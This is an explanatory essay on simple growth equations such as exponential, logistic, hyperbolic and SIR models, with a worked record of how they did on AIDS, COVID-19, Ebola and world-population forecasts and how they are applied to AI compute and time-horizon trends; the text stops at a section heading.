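# Simple dynamical models for forecasting AI capability trends and their track record

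## Growth equations and how their forecasts are scored

A simple dynamical model describes a complex system with a few quantities and a rule that uses their current values to calculate how fast each one changes. Epidemiologists use such models to project outbreaks, demographers to project populations, and economists to project the falling cost of solar panels and computer chips. Researchers have applied the same equations to the computing power developers use to train AI systems, the systems' test scores, the length of the tasks they can finish, and the risks that AI may bring.

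A forecast from a growth equation needs a starting value, one or two rates and sometimes a ceiling. It takes little effort to make, and it is easy to check because the equation gives a specific number for each date.

### Why a few variables might be enough

Nobody can predict any one of the millions of encounters in an epidemic, but the totals are easier to predict. Artzrouni (2020), in *Are models useful?*, an introduction to epidemic projection, gives the usual reasoning. If each of 100 infected people has a 0.123 probability of producing a new case, the modeller projects 12.3 new infections, relying on the law of large numbers. This works as long as the many small causes behind a total are roughly independent. Averaging does not remove a shock that affects all of them at once, such as a lockdown or, in AI, a decision by a few large companies to cut spending on chips.

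A single strong feedback can also make the details matter less. Early in an outbreak, for example, infected people infect others, and most of what is known about the disease affects the forecast through one growth rate. Technology costs seem to behave similarly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the costs of 53 technologies using only past prices. They found the long-term trends consistent enough to forecast from, even though each technology has its own history of causes. However, they started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known which group nuclear power would end up in.

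The third reason is lack of data. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 yearly points. A curve with many adjustable parameters can fit so few points exactly and still forecast badly, because it has fitted the noise.

The LessWrong essay *Mathematical simplicity bias and exponential functions* raises a standing objection to these models, which is that scientists like exponentials because they are convenient, and this doesn't make them more common in nature. Its main example is the radioactivity released at Chernobyl. Each isotope decays exponentially, but the mixture doesn't, because the fast-decaying isotopes dominate early and the slow ones later. A sum of growing exponentials isn't exponential either, but there the faster part dominates later. Take a total made of two equal parts, one doubling every year and the other every two years. The total's doubling time is about 16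 months at first and shrinks towards 12 as the faster part takes over. Growth therefore appears to be speeding up, although each part grows at a constant rate.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

In **exponential growth** the quantity x grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = rx

In the exponential growth equation dx/dt = rx, dx/dt is the speed at which x changes and r is the growth rate. The solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(rt), and the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r. With r = 0.1 per month, x doubles every 6.9 months and grows about 37-fold in three years. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line.

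**Logistic growth** adds a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

The term in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling K that remains. It is close to 1 at the start, so growth is nearly exponential at first, and it falls to 0 as x approaches K. In Artzrouni's epidemic reading, an infected person keeps meeting as many people as before, but more and more of them already have the disease. The resulting curve is S-shaped, with its inflection point at half the ceiling. If x starts at 1 with r = 0.1 per month and K = 100, the inflection point comes at month 46. The second half of the curve mirrors the first, which limits what the model can fit. The Covid-19 epidemics in China and South Korea in early 2020, for example, rose quickly and declined more slowly.

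In **hyperbolic growth** the growth rate itself rises with x:

dx/dt = kx²

The solution, x(t) = x(0)/(1 − kx(0)t), becomes infinite at time 1/(kx(0)). With x(0) = 1 and k = 0.1 per month, that happens at month 10. The first doubling takes 5 months, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Real quantities don't become infinite, so a hyperbolic forecast must fail by the time its solution does, at the latest. It can still correctly predict how doubling times shrink before then.

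The three examples start from the same value and grow at practically the same initial rate:

| Month | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 |
| 36 | 37 | 27 | – |
| 60 | 403 | 80 | – |

The exponential and the logistic differ by less than 2% after nine months and by a factor of five after five years. The early difference is well within the noise of most measurements, so early data hardly constrain a ceiling.

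### The SIR epidemic model

The SIR model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick introduced in 1927, tracks three groups: the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). With each group as a share of the population, the equations, in the form that *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* treats as the simplest, are:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

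dR/dt = γI

New infections depend on how often infected and susceptible people meet, with β as the infection rate. Infected people recover at the rate γ. At the start of an outbreak, when everyone is susceptible, the reproduction number is R₀ = β/γ.

Suppose β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day. An infected person stays infectious for 10 days on average and infects 0.3 people a day, so R₀ = 3. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day and double every 3.5 days. The number of infected people peaks when new infections equal recoveries. This happens when βS = γ, which means a third of the population is still susceptible.

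*Epidemic interventions* explains a shortcut for finding the height of the peak and the total share of people infected. The quantity S + I − (1/R₀) ln S stays constant throughout the outbreak, and it equals 1 at the start. At the peak, S = 1/3, which gives I = 0.30, so 30% of the population is infected. At the end of the epidemic, I = 0, which gives S = 0.06, so about 94% of people have caught the disease. More than a quarter of the population catches it after the peak.

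The model makes strong simplifying assumptions that people mix at random, become infectious as soon as they are infected, and have lasting immunity. *Epidemic interventions* defends it as a benchmark for more elaborate models, especially in the early exponential phase.

However, early growth alone does not determine how large an epidemic becomes. Infections from a second disease, with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, also grow at 0.2 per day and double every 3.5 days, but R₀ is only 1.4. Infections peak below 5% of the population, and 51% are eventually infected. A forecaster could not tell these two diseases apart from case counts in the first weeks. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 wave in England* explains that the early growth rate is easy to estimate from population data, while estimating R₀ also requires the time between one infection and the next,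 which generally takes individual-level data, often from households.

Even after the peak, a small difference in a rate can change a forecast substantially. Artzrouni fitted a model in which the growth rate of total US Covid-19 deaths halves at regular intervals, using data up to May 11, 2020, when daily deaths had just peaked. The model forecast a final total of 97,000 deaths if the growth rate halved every 11 days, and 259,000 if it halved every 14 days.

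### What stands in for capability

For AI there is no natural equivalent of a case count. Forecasters use four main stand-ins for capability:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model, which makes it an input to capability and only indirectly a measure of it.
- A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right.
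- The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve gives an AI a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks.

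Which equation fits depends partly on the measure. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The ECI avoids this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and equals 50% when the two match. They concede that one number can't fully capture capability and say they chose it for simplicity. In their results, for example, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

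The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so differences in the ECI are meaningful but a "doubling" is not. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Linear growth in the scores therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and reports of "linear progress" and "exponential progress" may describe the same models.

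### Scoring a growth forecast

Errors in forecasts of exponential growth are easier to compare in doublings than in percentages. A forecast of 10 for an outcome of 40 is 75% too low, and a forecast of 40 for an outcome of 10 is 300% too high, but both are off by two doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives how many months early or late the forecast was, which is often what a reader wants to know.

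In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) recounts that the longest measured 50% time horizon in mid-January 2026 was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. A steady exponential from 5 hours in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 has a doubling time of nearly 6 months and passes through 6.7 hours in early February. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, which would put progress 0.85 doublings, or five months, ahead of the forecast path. However, the estimate's 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes 6.7, so this single data point could not establish that the forecast was far off.

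It also matters whether the error is in the growth rate or in the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or 1.2 doublings. A forecast of the doubling time is therefore safer than a forecast of the horizon on a given date, such as 24 hours in December.

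Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how the difficulty of 228 tasks for AI varies with the time they take humans, and found that it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

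An error in an ECI forecast can be converted into time by dividing it by the slope of the trend. According to Epoch AI, the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of 3.5 points equals three months of progress. The 90% interval around a leading model's score is about 3 points either side, so checking a forecast against one model can't measure its error much more precisely than to within three months.

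A careful forecast includes a range, which also needs to be scored. The basic check is coverage, which means that over many forecasts, 80% intervals should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Checking only coverage rewards overly wide intervals, because a wide enough interval always contains the outcome. Epidemiologists therefore use the weighted interval score, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes as a measure of sharpness plus penalties for over- and underprediction. For a single 60% interval, the score is the width plus five times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, and lower is better. Cotra's 20th-to-80th percentile range ran from 15 to 40 hours, or 1.4 doublings. Measured in doublings, it would score 1.4 if it contained the outcome and 6.4 if the outcome were 80 hours, one doubling above the range. A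 range of 7.5 to 80 hours would score 3.4 in both cases.

Cotra's range is also hard to score in practice. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and nearly all of the range is above 16 hours.

AI forecasts are few and recent, so much of the evidence has to come from backtests. Farmer and Lafond pretended to stand at each past date, fitted the trend to the latest five yearly changes in cost and forecast the years that followed, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, since the later data cannot influence the fit. It also shows how uncertainty should widen. In their basic model, with τ the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes in the fit, the expected squared error, in units of the technology's yearly noise, is

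((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ term comes from new shocks accumulating, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the initial estimate of the trend. For m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5 times the yearly noise after one year and 7.7 times after ten. Faster-improving technologies also had noisier trends. A forecaster who extends a steep, short trend with a narrow uncertainty band is probably overconfident.

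Finally, a forecast should be compared with a naive baseline, usually that the recent growth rate continues. For Cotra's question, this baseline gave somewhat less than 20 hours, so the extra judgement that raised the median to 24 improved the forecast only if the outcome was above roughly 22. More complex models are often only slightly more accurate than such baselines. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with cumulative production. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two laws' errors were mostly similar in direction and size.

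## The record on epidemics and world population

Epidemiologists and demographers have used these equations to make forecasts for decades, and many of the outcomes are now known. Several curves that fitted their data closely later gave forecasts that were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### A symmetric curve for AIDS

In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, of the University of Southern California, forecast that new AIDS cases in the United States were about to decline. They relied on Farr's law, an 1840 rule that epidemics rise and fall along a symmetrical bell-shaped curve. To apply it, a forecaster divides each year's cases by the previous year's to get a growth ratio, then divides each growth ratio by the one before. Under Farr's law, this second ratio stays constant. Bregman and Langmuir used a value of 0.8647, according to Nishiura (2007), *Lessons from previous predictions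 of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*.

The forecast starts from 19,333 cases in 1987, 21,978 in 1988 and 21,604 in 1989, according to The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990). The ratio of 1989 cases to 1988 cases is 0.983. Multiplying it by 0.8647 gives the next year's ratio, 0.850, which implies 18,363 cases in 1990. Repeating this each year gives about 4,700 cases in 1993 and 921 in 1995, by which time the epidemic would have totaled 200,000 cases.

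The later counts in the table come from *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999* and cover adults and adolescents:

| Year | Forecast | Later count | Forecast too low by (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 21,978 | 35,447 | 0.7 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 48,634 | 1.4 |
| 1993 | 4,700 | 78,834 | 4.1 |
| 1995 | 921 | 68,505 | 6.2 |

Some of this error comes from the data. The later count for 1987 is 28,564, almost 50% higher than the figure Bregman and Langmuir had, because officials corrected the numbers and broadened the definition of AIDS. Scaling the whole forecast up by the same proportion cuts the error to 0.1 doublings for 1988 and 0.8 for 1990, but the error for 1995 is still 5.7. The cumulative count reached 197,000 by the end of 1990, nearly the forecast total for the whole epidemic, and was 774,467 ten years later, according to CDC's *HIV and AIDS*.

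Bregman and Langmuir left out the delay between infection and illness. Stoto's *Models of the Demographic Effect of AIDS* reports from US studies that about half of infected adults develop AIDS within ten years. Most of the patients of the early 1990s therefore already carried the virus when the forecast came out. Critics pointed this out immediately. According to Nishiura, they cited a survey-based estimate of HIV infections that was five times the number of future AIDS cases in the forecast.

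A method called back-calculation uses the delay directly. If I(s) is the number of new infections at time s, and g(x) is the share of infected people who develop AIDS x years after infection, then the number of new AIDS cases at time t is

A(t) = ∫ I(s) g(t − s) ds

The forecaster knows A from case reports and g from medical studies, solves for past infections, and runs the equation forward. According to Stoto, Brookmeyer used this method in 1991 and found that new infections had peaked in the mid-1980s and that AIDS cases would not peak until the mid-1990s. The count peaked in 1992 and 1993, and a broader case definition that took effect in 1993 contributed to the peak. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* describes how the official US projections from back-calculation started too high and came down as estimates of HIV prevalence and the incubation period improved. Those errors were much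 smaller than the symmetric curve's error for 1995, which was a factor of 74.

### Did a simple HIV model beat the WHO's?

A popular story about AIDS forecasting supports using simple models. In *Coronavirus*, the economist John Kay recounts that the World Health Organization (WHO) built a complex model on detailed demographic data, and that the mathematicians Robert May and Roy Anderson made gloomier and more accurate projections with a much simpler one. According to Kay, the WHO's modellers did not distinguish between sex with ten people and sex ten times with the same person.

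The number of infections can depend heavily on whether encounters are with different partners or the same one. Suppose an infected person has a 3% chance of passing on the virus in each encounter. A hundred encounters with a hundred different partners then cause three infections on average, while a hundred encounters with one partner cause at most one. Anderson and May therefore counted partners. In their simplest model, the reproduction number is R₀ = Dbc, where D is the length of the incubation period, b is the probability of infecting a partner, and c is the number of new partners per year.

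However, Kay names the wrong opponent. His source is a 2004 article by May. *En komparativ analyse af to samtidige modeller for udbredelse af HIV/AIDS* (Frier and Pedersen, 2004) makes clear that May's target was a model by the demographer John Bongaarts for the Population Council, a research organisation in New York. The WHO's own model was fairly simple. According to Stoto, its analysts estimated past infections from surveys, then used the incubation period to project future AIDS cases.

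In 1991, the WHO projected too few HIV infections for 2000. The UN's *Global Spread Of HIV/AIDS Epidemic* (2000) put the number of people living with HIV at 36.1 million, over 50% above the projection, which implies that the WHO had projected about 24 million. But the WHO's current estimate for 2000 is 27.9 million. Against that estimate, the projection was about 14% too low, or 0.2 doublings over nine years, which is a good result for an epidemic forecast. The UN's 2000 figure was further from the current estimate than the 1991 projection was.

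Frier and Pedersen compared the two models that May had in mind. Bongaarts's model gave roughly the right HIV prevalence for many of the worst-hit African countries but ruled out a decline in their populations. Anderson, May and McLean concluded from theirs that AIDS could turn population growth negative within a few decades, and Frier and Pedersen wrote in 2004 that this had already happened. They attributed the difference between the models mainly to Bongaarts's unrealistic description of sexual behaviour, and only partly accepted May's explanation.

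Evidence from Zimbabwe is less favourable to the simple model. *Documenting and explaining the HIV decline in east Zimbabwe* tested the prediction that population growth would turn negative, using a population in Manicaland province. In the worst-affected towns, where HIV prevalence was 33%, growth fell from 2.9% a year to 1.0% but stayed positive. May's side identified a severe effect that Bongaarts missed, but probably overstated it.

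More detail did not help the modellers agree, either. At a 1989 workshop, six teams ran their models on a common set of inputs. Stoto reports that in the middle scenario their projections of HIV prevalence after 25 years ranged from 2.8% to 39.5%, a spread of 3.8 doublings. Detailed models could also overestimate. Using a simulation of individual sexual contacts in South Africa, modellers expected 5.7 million infections there by 2000, but the current estimate in *Modelling the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) epidemic* is 3.3 million.

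### COVID-19 forecasts

Researchers used the first COVID-19 models to show that there was a threat. In January 2020, Joseph Wu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong noticed a handful of cases in Thailand and Japan. Only a small share of Wuhan's residents travel abroad in any week, so even a few infected travellers implied a large outbreak in the city. After working with the Chinese health authorities, the team estimated that there were tens of thousands of cases, when the official count was a couple of thousand. Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* also describes how Lauren Ancel Meyers, a modeller in Texas, found in February that the virus was spreading about twice as fast as SARS had. Her first readers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and elsewhere told her she must be wrong.

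These warnings were correct, and so was anyone who extended the curve for a few weeks. Reported US deaths rose from fewer than 100 in mid-March to about 30,000 in mid-April. That growth rate was the best available guide in March, but it failed when extrapolated for another month. Another 300-fold increase would have meant 9 million deaths by mid-May, more than six doublings above the actual number of just under 90,000.

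The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington expected a decline and erred in the opposite direction. Its first model, used until late April 2020, fitted a symmetric curve to deaths. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* traces this choice to Farr's law and notes that the outbreak in Wuhan was roughly symmetric. Elsewhere the peak was flatter and the decline slower. In early April IHME forecast about 60,000 US deaths by August 4. The country passed that number before the end of April and had recorded about 157,000 deaths by August 4, so the forecast was 1.4 doublings too low after four months.

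IHME's forecast ranges were also much too narrow. Roman Marchant and colleagues found in 2020 that the next day's deaths fell outside the model's 95% intervals as much as 70% of the time. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) explains that one reason was that IHME fitted cumulative deaths but treated the errors on successive days as independent, even though each day's total includes the previous day's. The institute later added a variant of the SIR model, and the third version of its model was the most accurate of seven in one comparison.

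*COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* applied Farr's law to the pandemic worldwide and projected that new cases and deaths would both fall significantly by June 10, 2020. Worldwide daily cases were instead higher in June than in April, and they kept rising. This forecast, the AIDS forecast and the first IHME model all predicted the end of an epidemic months or years too early because they assumed a symmetric curve.

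The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov built a far more detailed model for the University of Illinois. It covered how students study, eat and party, how well testing and isolation would work, and how many virus particles a person emits when talking through a mask. It suggested that masks, contact tracing and two tests a week for every student would prevent exponential spread. One week into the autumn semester of 2020, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving. Some students had gone to parties knowing they were infected, which Goldenfeld said the team had not anticipated.

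A made-up example shows why a few rule-breakers can matter so much. Suppose an infected student would normally infect three others, and isolation reduces this to 0.9. Each case that arrives on campus then leads to about ten cases in total before the chain dies out. If 10% of infected students ignore isolation, the average number infected by each student rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.11, and the outbreak grows. Modelling aerosols in more detail would not have corrected the assumption that every infected student isolates.

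Single cases like these could be bad luck, so the best evidence comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from more than 90 research groups in a common format before the outcomes were known. Estee Cramer, Evan Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 of the models on weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. They compared them with a baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal this week's, with a range based on past changes. Two-thirds of the models beat the baseline, so nine experienced teams would have done at least as well by assuming no change. Combining the teams' forecasts gave the most consistently accurate results.

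Cramer and colleagues also found that the error 20 weeks ahead was three to five times the error one week ahead. The error grew less than it would under steady compounding, because deaths rise and fall in waves rather than drifting indefinitely away from their starting level.

Sudhakar and colleagues looked for bias in a single influential model, which the University of Texas ran for the Austin area. They compared 246 sets of forecasts from August 2020 to April 2022, looking 1 to 20 days ahead, with the actual numbers of hospital patients, intensive-care patients and deaths. The forecasts were too high, especially for intensive care from 15 days onwards, and the bias was weakest for deaths. The bias was also predictable from recent trends, as overforecasts were significantly larger when the outcome had risen over the previous two weeks than when it had fallen, especially 10 and 20 days ahead.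 In one comparison, the error for hospital patients was on average 126 patients higher in rising periods than in falling ones.

They conclude from this that all compartmental models, including SIR, share the same structural bias. One model of one metropolitan area is too little evidence for that conclusion. The errors are also measured in numbers of patients, so they would tend to be larger whenever hospitals were fuller. The finding about timing is still useful, because a forecaster who knew only that cases were rising could have improved the forecasts by lowering them.

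### Why errors grow

The most important cause is that people react to the epidemic. Quanta Magazine contrasts epidemics with hurricanes, whose paths don't depend on whether residents evacuate. When cases rise, people stay at home, and the growth rate measured last week no longer applies. Many people in large cities isolated themselves before any government ordered them to. This reaction makes forecasts too high during surges, which is the bias Sudhakar and colleagues found. Relaxing precautions has the opposite effect, and it helps explain why deaths fell more slowly than the symmetric curves implied.

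A second problem is that nobody observes infections directly. If officials detect a constant share of infections, reported cases are too low but still grow at the right rate. If the share changes, the growth rate is wrong too. Suppose infections double every 7 days while the share that tests detect doubles every 14 days. Reported cases then double every 4.7 days, and when testing stops expanding, their growth slows even though infections still double every 7 days. Infections without symptoms made this problem worse for COVID-19. Sam Abbott, a modeller in London, and his colleagues gradually realised that their usual methods for estimating the reproduction number became unreliable when many cases went undetected.

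Japanese forecasters of AIDS made a mistake of this kind. They assumed that there were 5.1 HIV infections for every one reported, a ratio they took from the share of AIDS patients already diagnosed with HIV. They also assumed that infections would grow linearly. Nishiura found that their AIDS forecasts were too high for all three transmission routes in the study.

Finally, small errors in the growth rate accumulate. If cases double every four days and the forecaster estimates three, the forecast is 50% too high after one week and five times the true number after four. The error, measured in doublings, is proportional to the length of the forecast. Better data can shrink this error but can't remove the other two, because data from before a lockdown doesn't show how people will behave during it.

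### Averted warnings and wrong forecasts

A forecast can miss because people react to the threat. On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that COVID-19 would kill 2.2 million people in the United States and 510,000 in Great Britain if neither governments nor individuals changed anything, which they called unlikely in the same report. Governments closed schools and businesses within days, and vaccines arrived before most people had caught the virus. COVID-19 killed a little over 1.1 million people in the United States over the following three years.

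Comparing 2.2 million with 1.1 million is therefore a poor test of the model's quality, because the condition did not hold. A fair test must use the parts that don't depend on that condition. These include the growth before anyone reacted and the assumed death rate of about 0.9% of those infected, which was close to later estimates for rich countries before vaccination.

A warning can also be a poor forecast if people act to avert the outcome. In September 2014 the CDC estimated that, without more interventions or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported Ebola cases by January 20, 2015. The actual number was below 20,000. The CDC had also modelled a scenario in which moving patients into treatment centres and safer settings nearly ended the epidemic by the same date. But cases in Liberia began to fall before many of the new treatment beds opened, partly because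 communities had changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick. The "no change" scenario was never likely, so it was a poor basis for planning.

Forecasters should blame a miss on people heeding their warning only if two conditions hold: they stated the forecast's assumptions in advance, and the reaction would push the outcome in the direction of the miss. Bregman and Langmuir's forecast fails the second condition, because public alarm about AIDS could have reduced the number of cases, but there were 74 times more than forecast. IHME's forecast of 60,000 deaths was also too low, so it fails for the same reason. The Illinois forecast assumed that students would follow the rules, and Goldenfeld argued that its purpose was to find out whether a set of measures could work, rather than to predict case numbers. That is a fair description of the model, but the university used it to decide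 whether to reopen, and that decision also required a forecast of compliance.

### World population and the infinity of November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted about two dozen estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years with the formula

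N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that growth is almost exactly hyperbolic, and the population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is November 13, 2026.

In most species, more individuals means more competition for food, so growth slows. The paper argued that a larger human population might grow faster, because people share knowledge and combine their efforts against nature. The economist Michael Kremer made this idea more explicit in 1993. If each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces inventions at twice the rate. As long as people use the extra food from these inventions to raise more children, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

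The following table compares the formula, at the start of each year, with United Nations estimates:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −0.2 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +0.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +0.6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +1.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | +3.5 |

On Friday, November 13, 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The formula had nonetheless stayed within about 12% of the actual population for 40 years, and its estimates were too low until the 1990s. A critic who checked it only against population data in 1990 would have found little to object to.

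The growth rate dropped below the formula's prediction in the mid-1970s, some twenty years before the population itself did. In the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.3% in 2000 and under 1% today. Since 1974 the world has added a billion people every 11 to 13 years, which is close to linear growth.

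Growth slowed because the last step in Kremer's chain failed. Technology kept improving and incomes rose, but parents stopped having more children as they grew richer. Child mortality fell, so parents needed fewer births to reach a given family size. Girls stayed in school longer, more families moved to cities, and contraception became widely available. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have just over two today. No one could have foreseen this change from two thousand years of population totals alone, because the feedback had held throughout that period.

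Demographers who tracked births and deaths by age made more accurate forecasts than von Foerster's formula did. In 1958 the UN projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, within 3% of the actual population. Their method has far more parts than the formula, but its main advantage was that it treated birth rates as a separate quantity that could change.

### World output and the year 2047

In principle, world output could keep accelerating after population growth slowed, because richer societies can invest in research even if they have fewer children. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Unlike von Foerster's formula, the model includes random shocks whose effects carry forward, so it produces a range of possible futures. In the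 median one, output becomes infinite in 2047.

Roodman took the model's prediction of infinite economic output as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than recent decades of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. A version of the model that included natural resources could also end in collapse. He considered AI the most plausible cause if growth did accelerate again. Models of AI research use the same kind of feedback.

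The projected date is 21 years away, but the lesson from population is to check the growth rate first. In the simplest hyperbolic model, the growth rate equals one divided by the years remaining, which would now be nearly 5% a year. Roodman estimated a weaker feedback than that model assumes, so the required rate is even higher. World output has been growing at about 3% a year, with no upward trend since the 1970s. Random shocks could account for some of the shortfall, but half a century without acceleration is considerable evidence that the old feedback has stopped working. A forecaster who expects it to resume needs a reason from outside the historical series.

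### Is AI progress like early COVID?

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. It compares people who saw AI as a bubble or a plateau with the politicians and journalists who treated COVID-19 as a remote possibility when the exponential trend had already made its scale obvious. Schrittwieser extended METR's time-horizon trend to forecast that models would be able to work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. The best 50% time horizon was then a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, if METR's very uncertain central estimate is right.

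People made the same basic error about COVID-19 in February 2020 and about AI in September 2025. They judged the trend by its current level, which was unimpressive, and ignored its growth rate. Extending the curve for a few doublings would have given them better forecasts than their intuition did. Both trends were also hard to measure. Limited testing distorted the COVID-19 curve, and METR's tasks became too short to measure the best models reliably.

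The reason for expecting growth to continue is different, however. Each infected person infects others, and epidemiologists can study that process separately from the case counts by tracing contacts and measuring how long people stay infectious. In February 2020 they knew the mechanism behind the growth as well as the case counts. An AI that can do a four-hour task doesn't produce one that can do an eight-hour task, except to the extent that AI speeds up AI research. Growth in the time horizon has depended on companies spending more on chips, data and researchers, and spending on each can change separately.

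Epidemics also differ from AI capability in having a known ceiling. Everyone knew in 2020 that infections could not exceed the population, so the argument was about how soon growth would slow and at what share of the population. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for the length of task an AI can complete, so sceptics can't point to a number at which growth must stop. COVID-19 isn't evidence that this growth will go on for long either, because US deaths kept their early growth rate for only about a month.

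Choosing COVID-19 as the example also introduces a selection effect, because it is the outbreak in which ignoring the curve proved disastrous. A commentator who extended the Ebola curve in September 2014 would have looked just as perceptive at the time, but would have been wrong by nearly five doublings within four months.

Fear of an epidemic reduces contacts and slows its growth, which is why epidemic forecasts tend to be too high during surges. Human reactions may have the opposite effect on AI progress, because a forecast of rapid progress can attract investment that buys more computing power. Such a forecast can also lead to regulation, or to a crash if revenues disappoint investors. So although lowering the forecast whenever the trend was rising would have improved the Austin hospital forecasts, there is no clear justification for doing the same with AI.

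## Forecasts from the growth of training compute

Forecasters have been fitting exponentials to training compute for longer than to any other measure of AI. Compute is easier to estimate than capability, and it grows because of cheaper chips and bigger budgets, which economists already study. To forecast AI progress from compute, forecasters must also assume how much the extra compute improves capability.

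### From chip prices to capability

The reasoning starts from Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, and the number of operations a dollar buys has grown at a similar, though less steady, pace. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore roughly double its largest training run every two years. If the budget grows as well, the two rates multiply:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

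Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together imply 5.2-fold annual growth in compute. Measured training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so a compute forecast is mostly a forecast of what a few companies will spend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower cost growth over a longer period, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1.

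Scaling laws are the basis for linking compute to capability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of its training compute, with an exponent of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. The relationship holds over many orders of magnitude, but there is no similar law for how low the error must be before a model can repair a program or prove a theorem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale explain about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models, and better methods explain the rest.

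### The 3.4-month doubling

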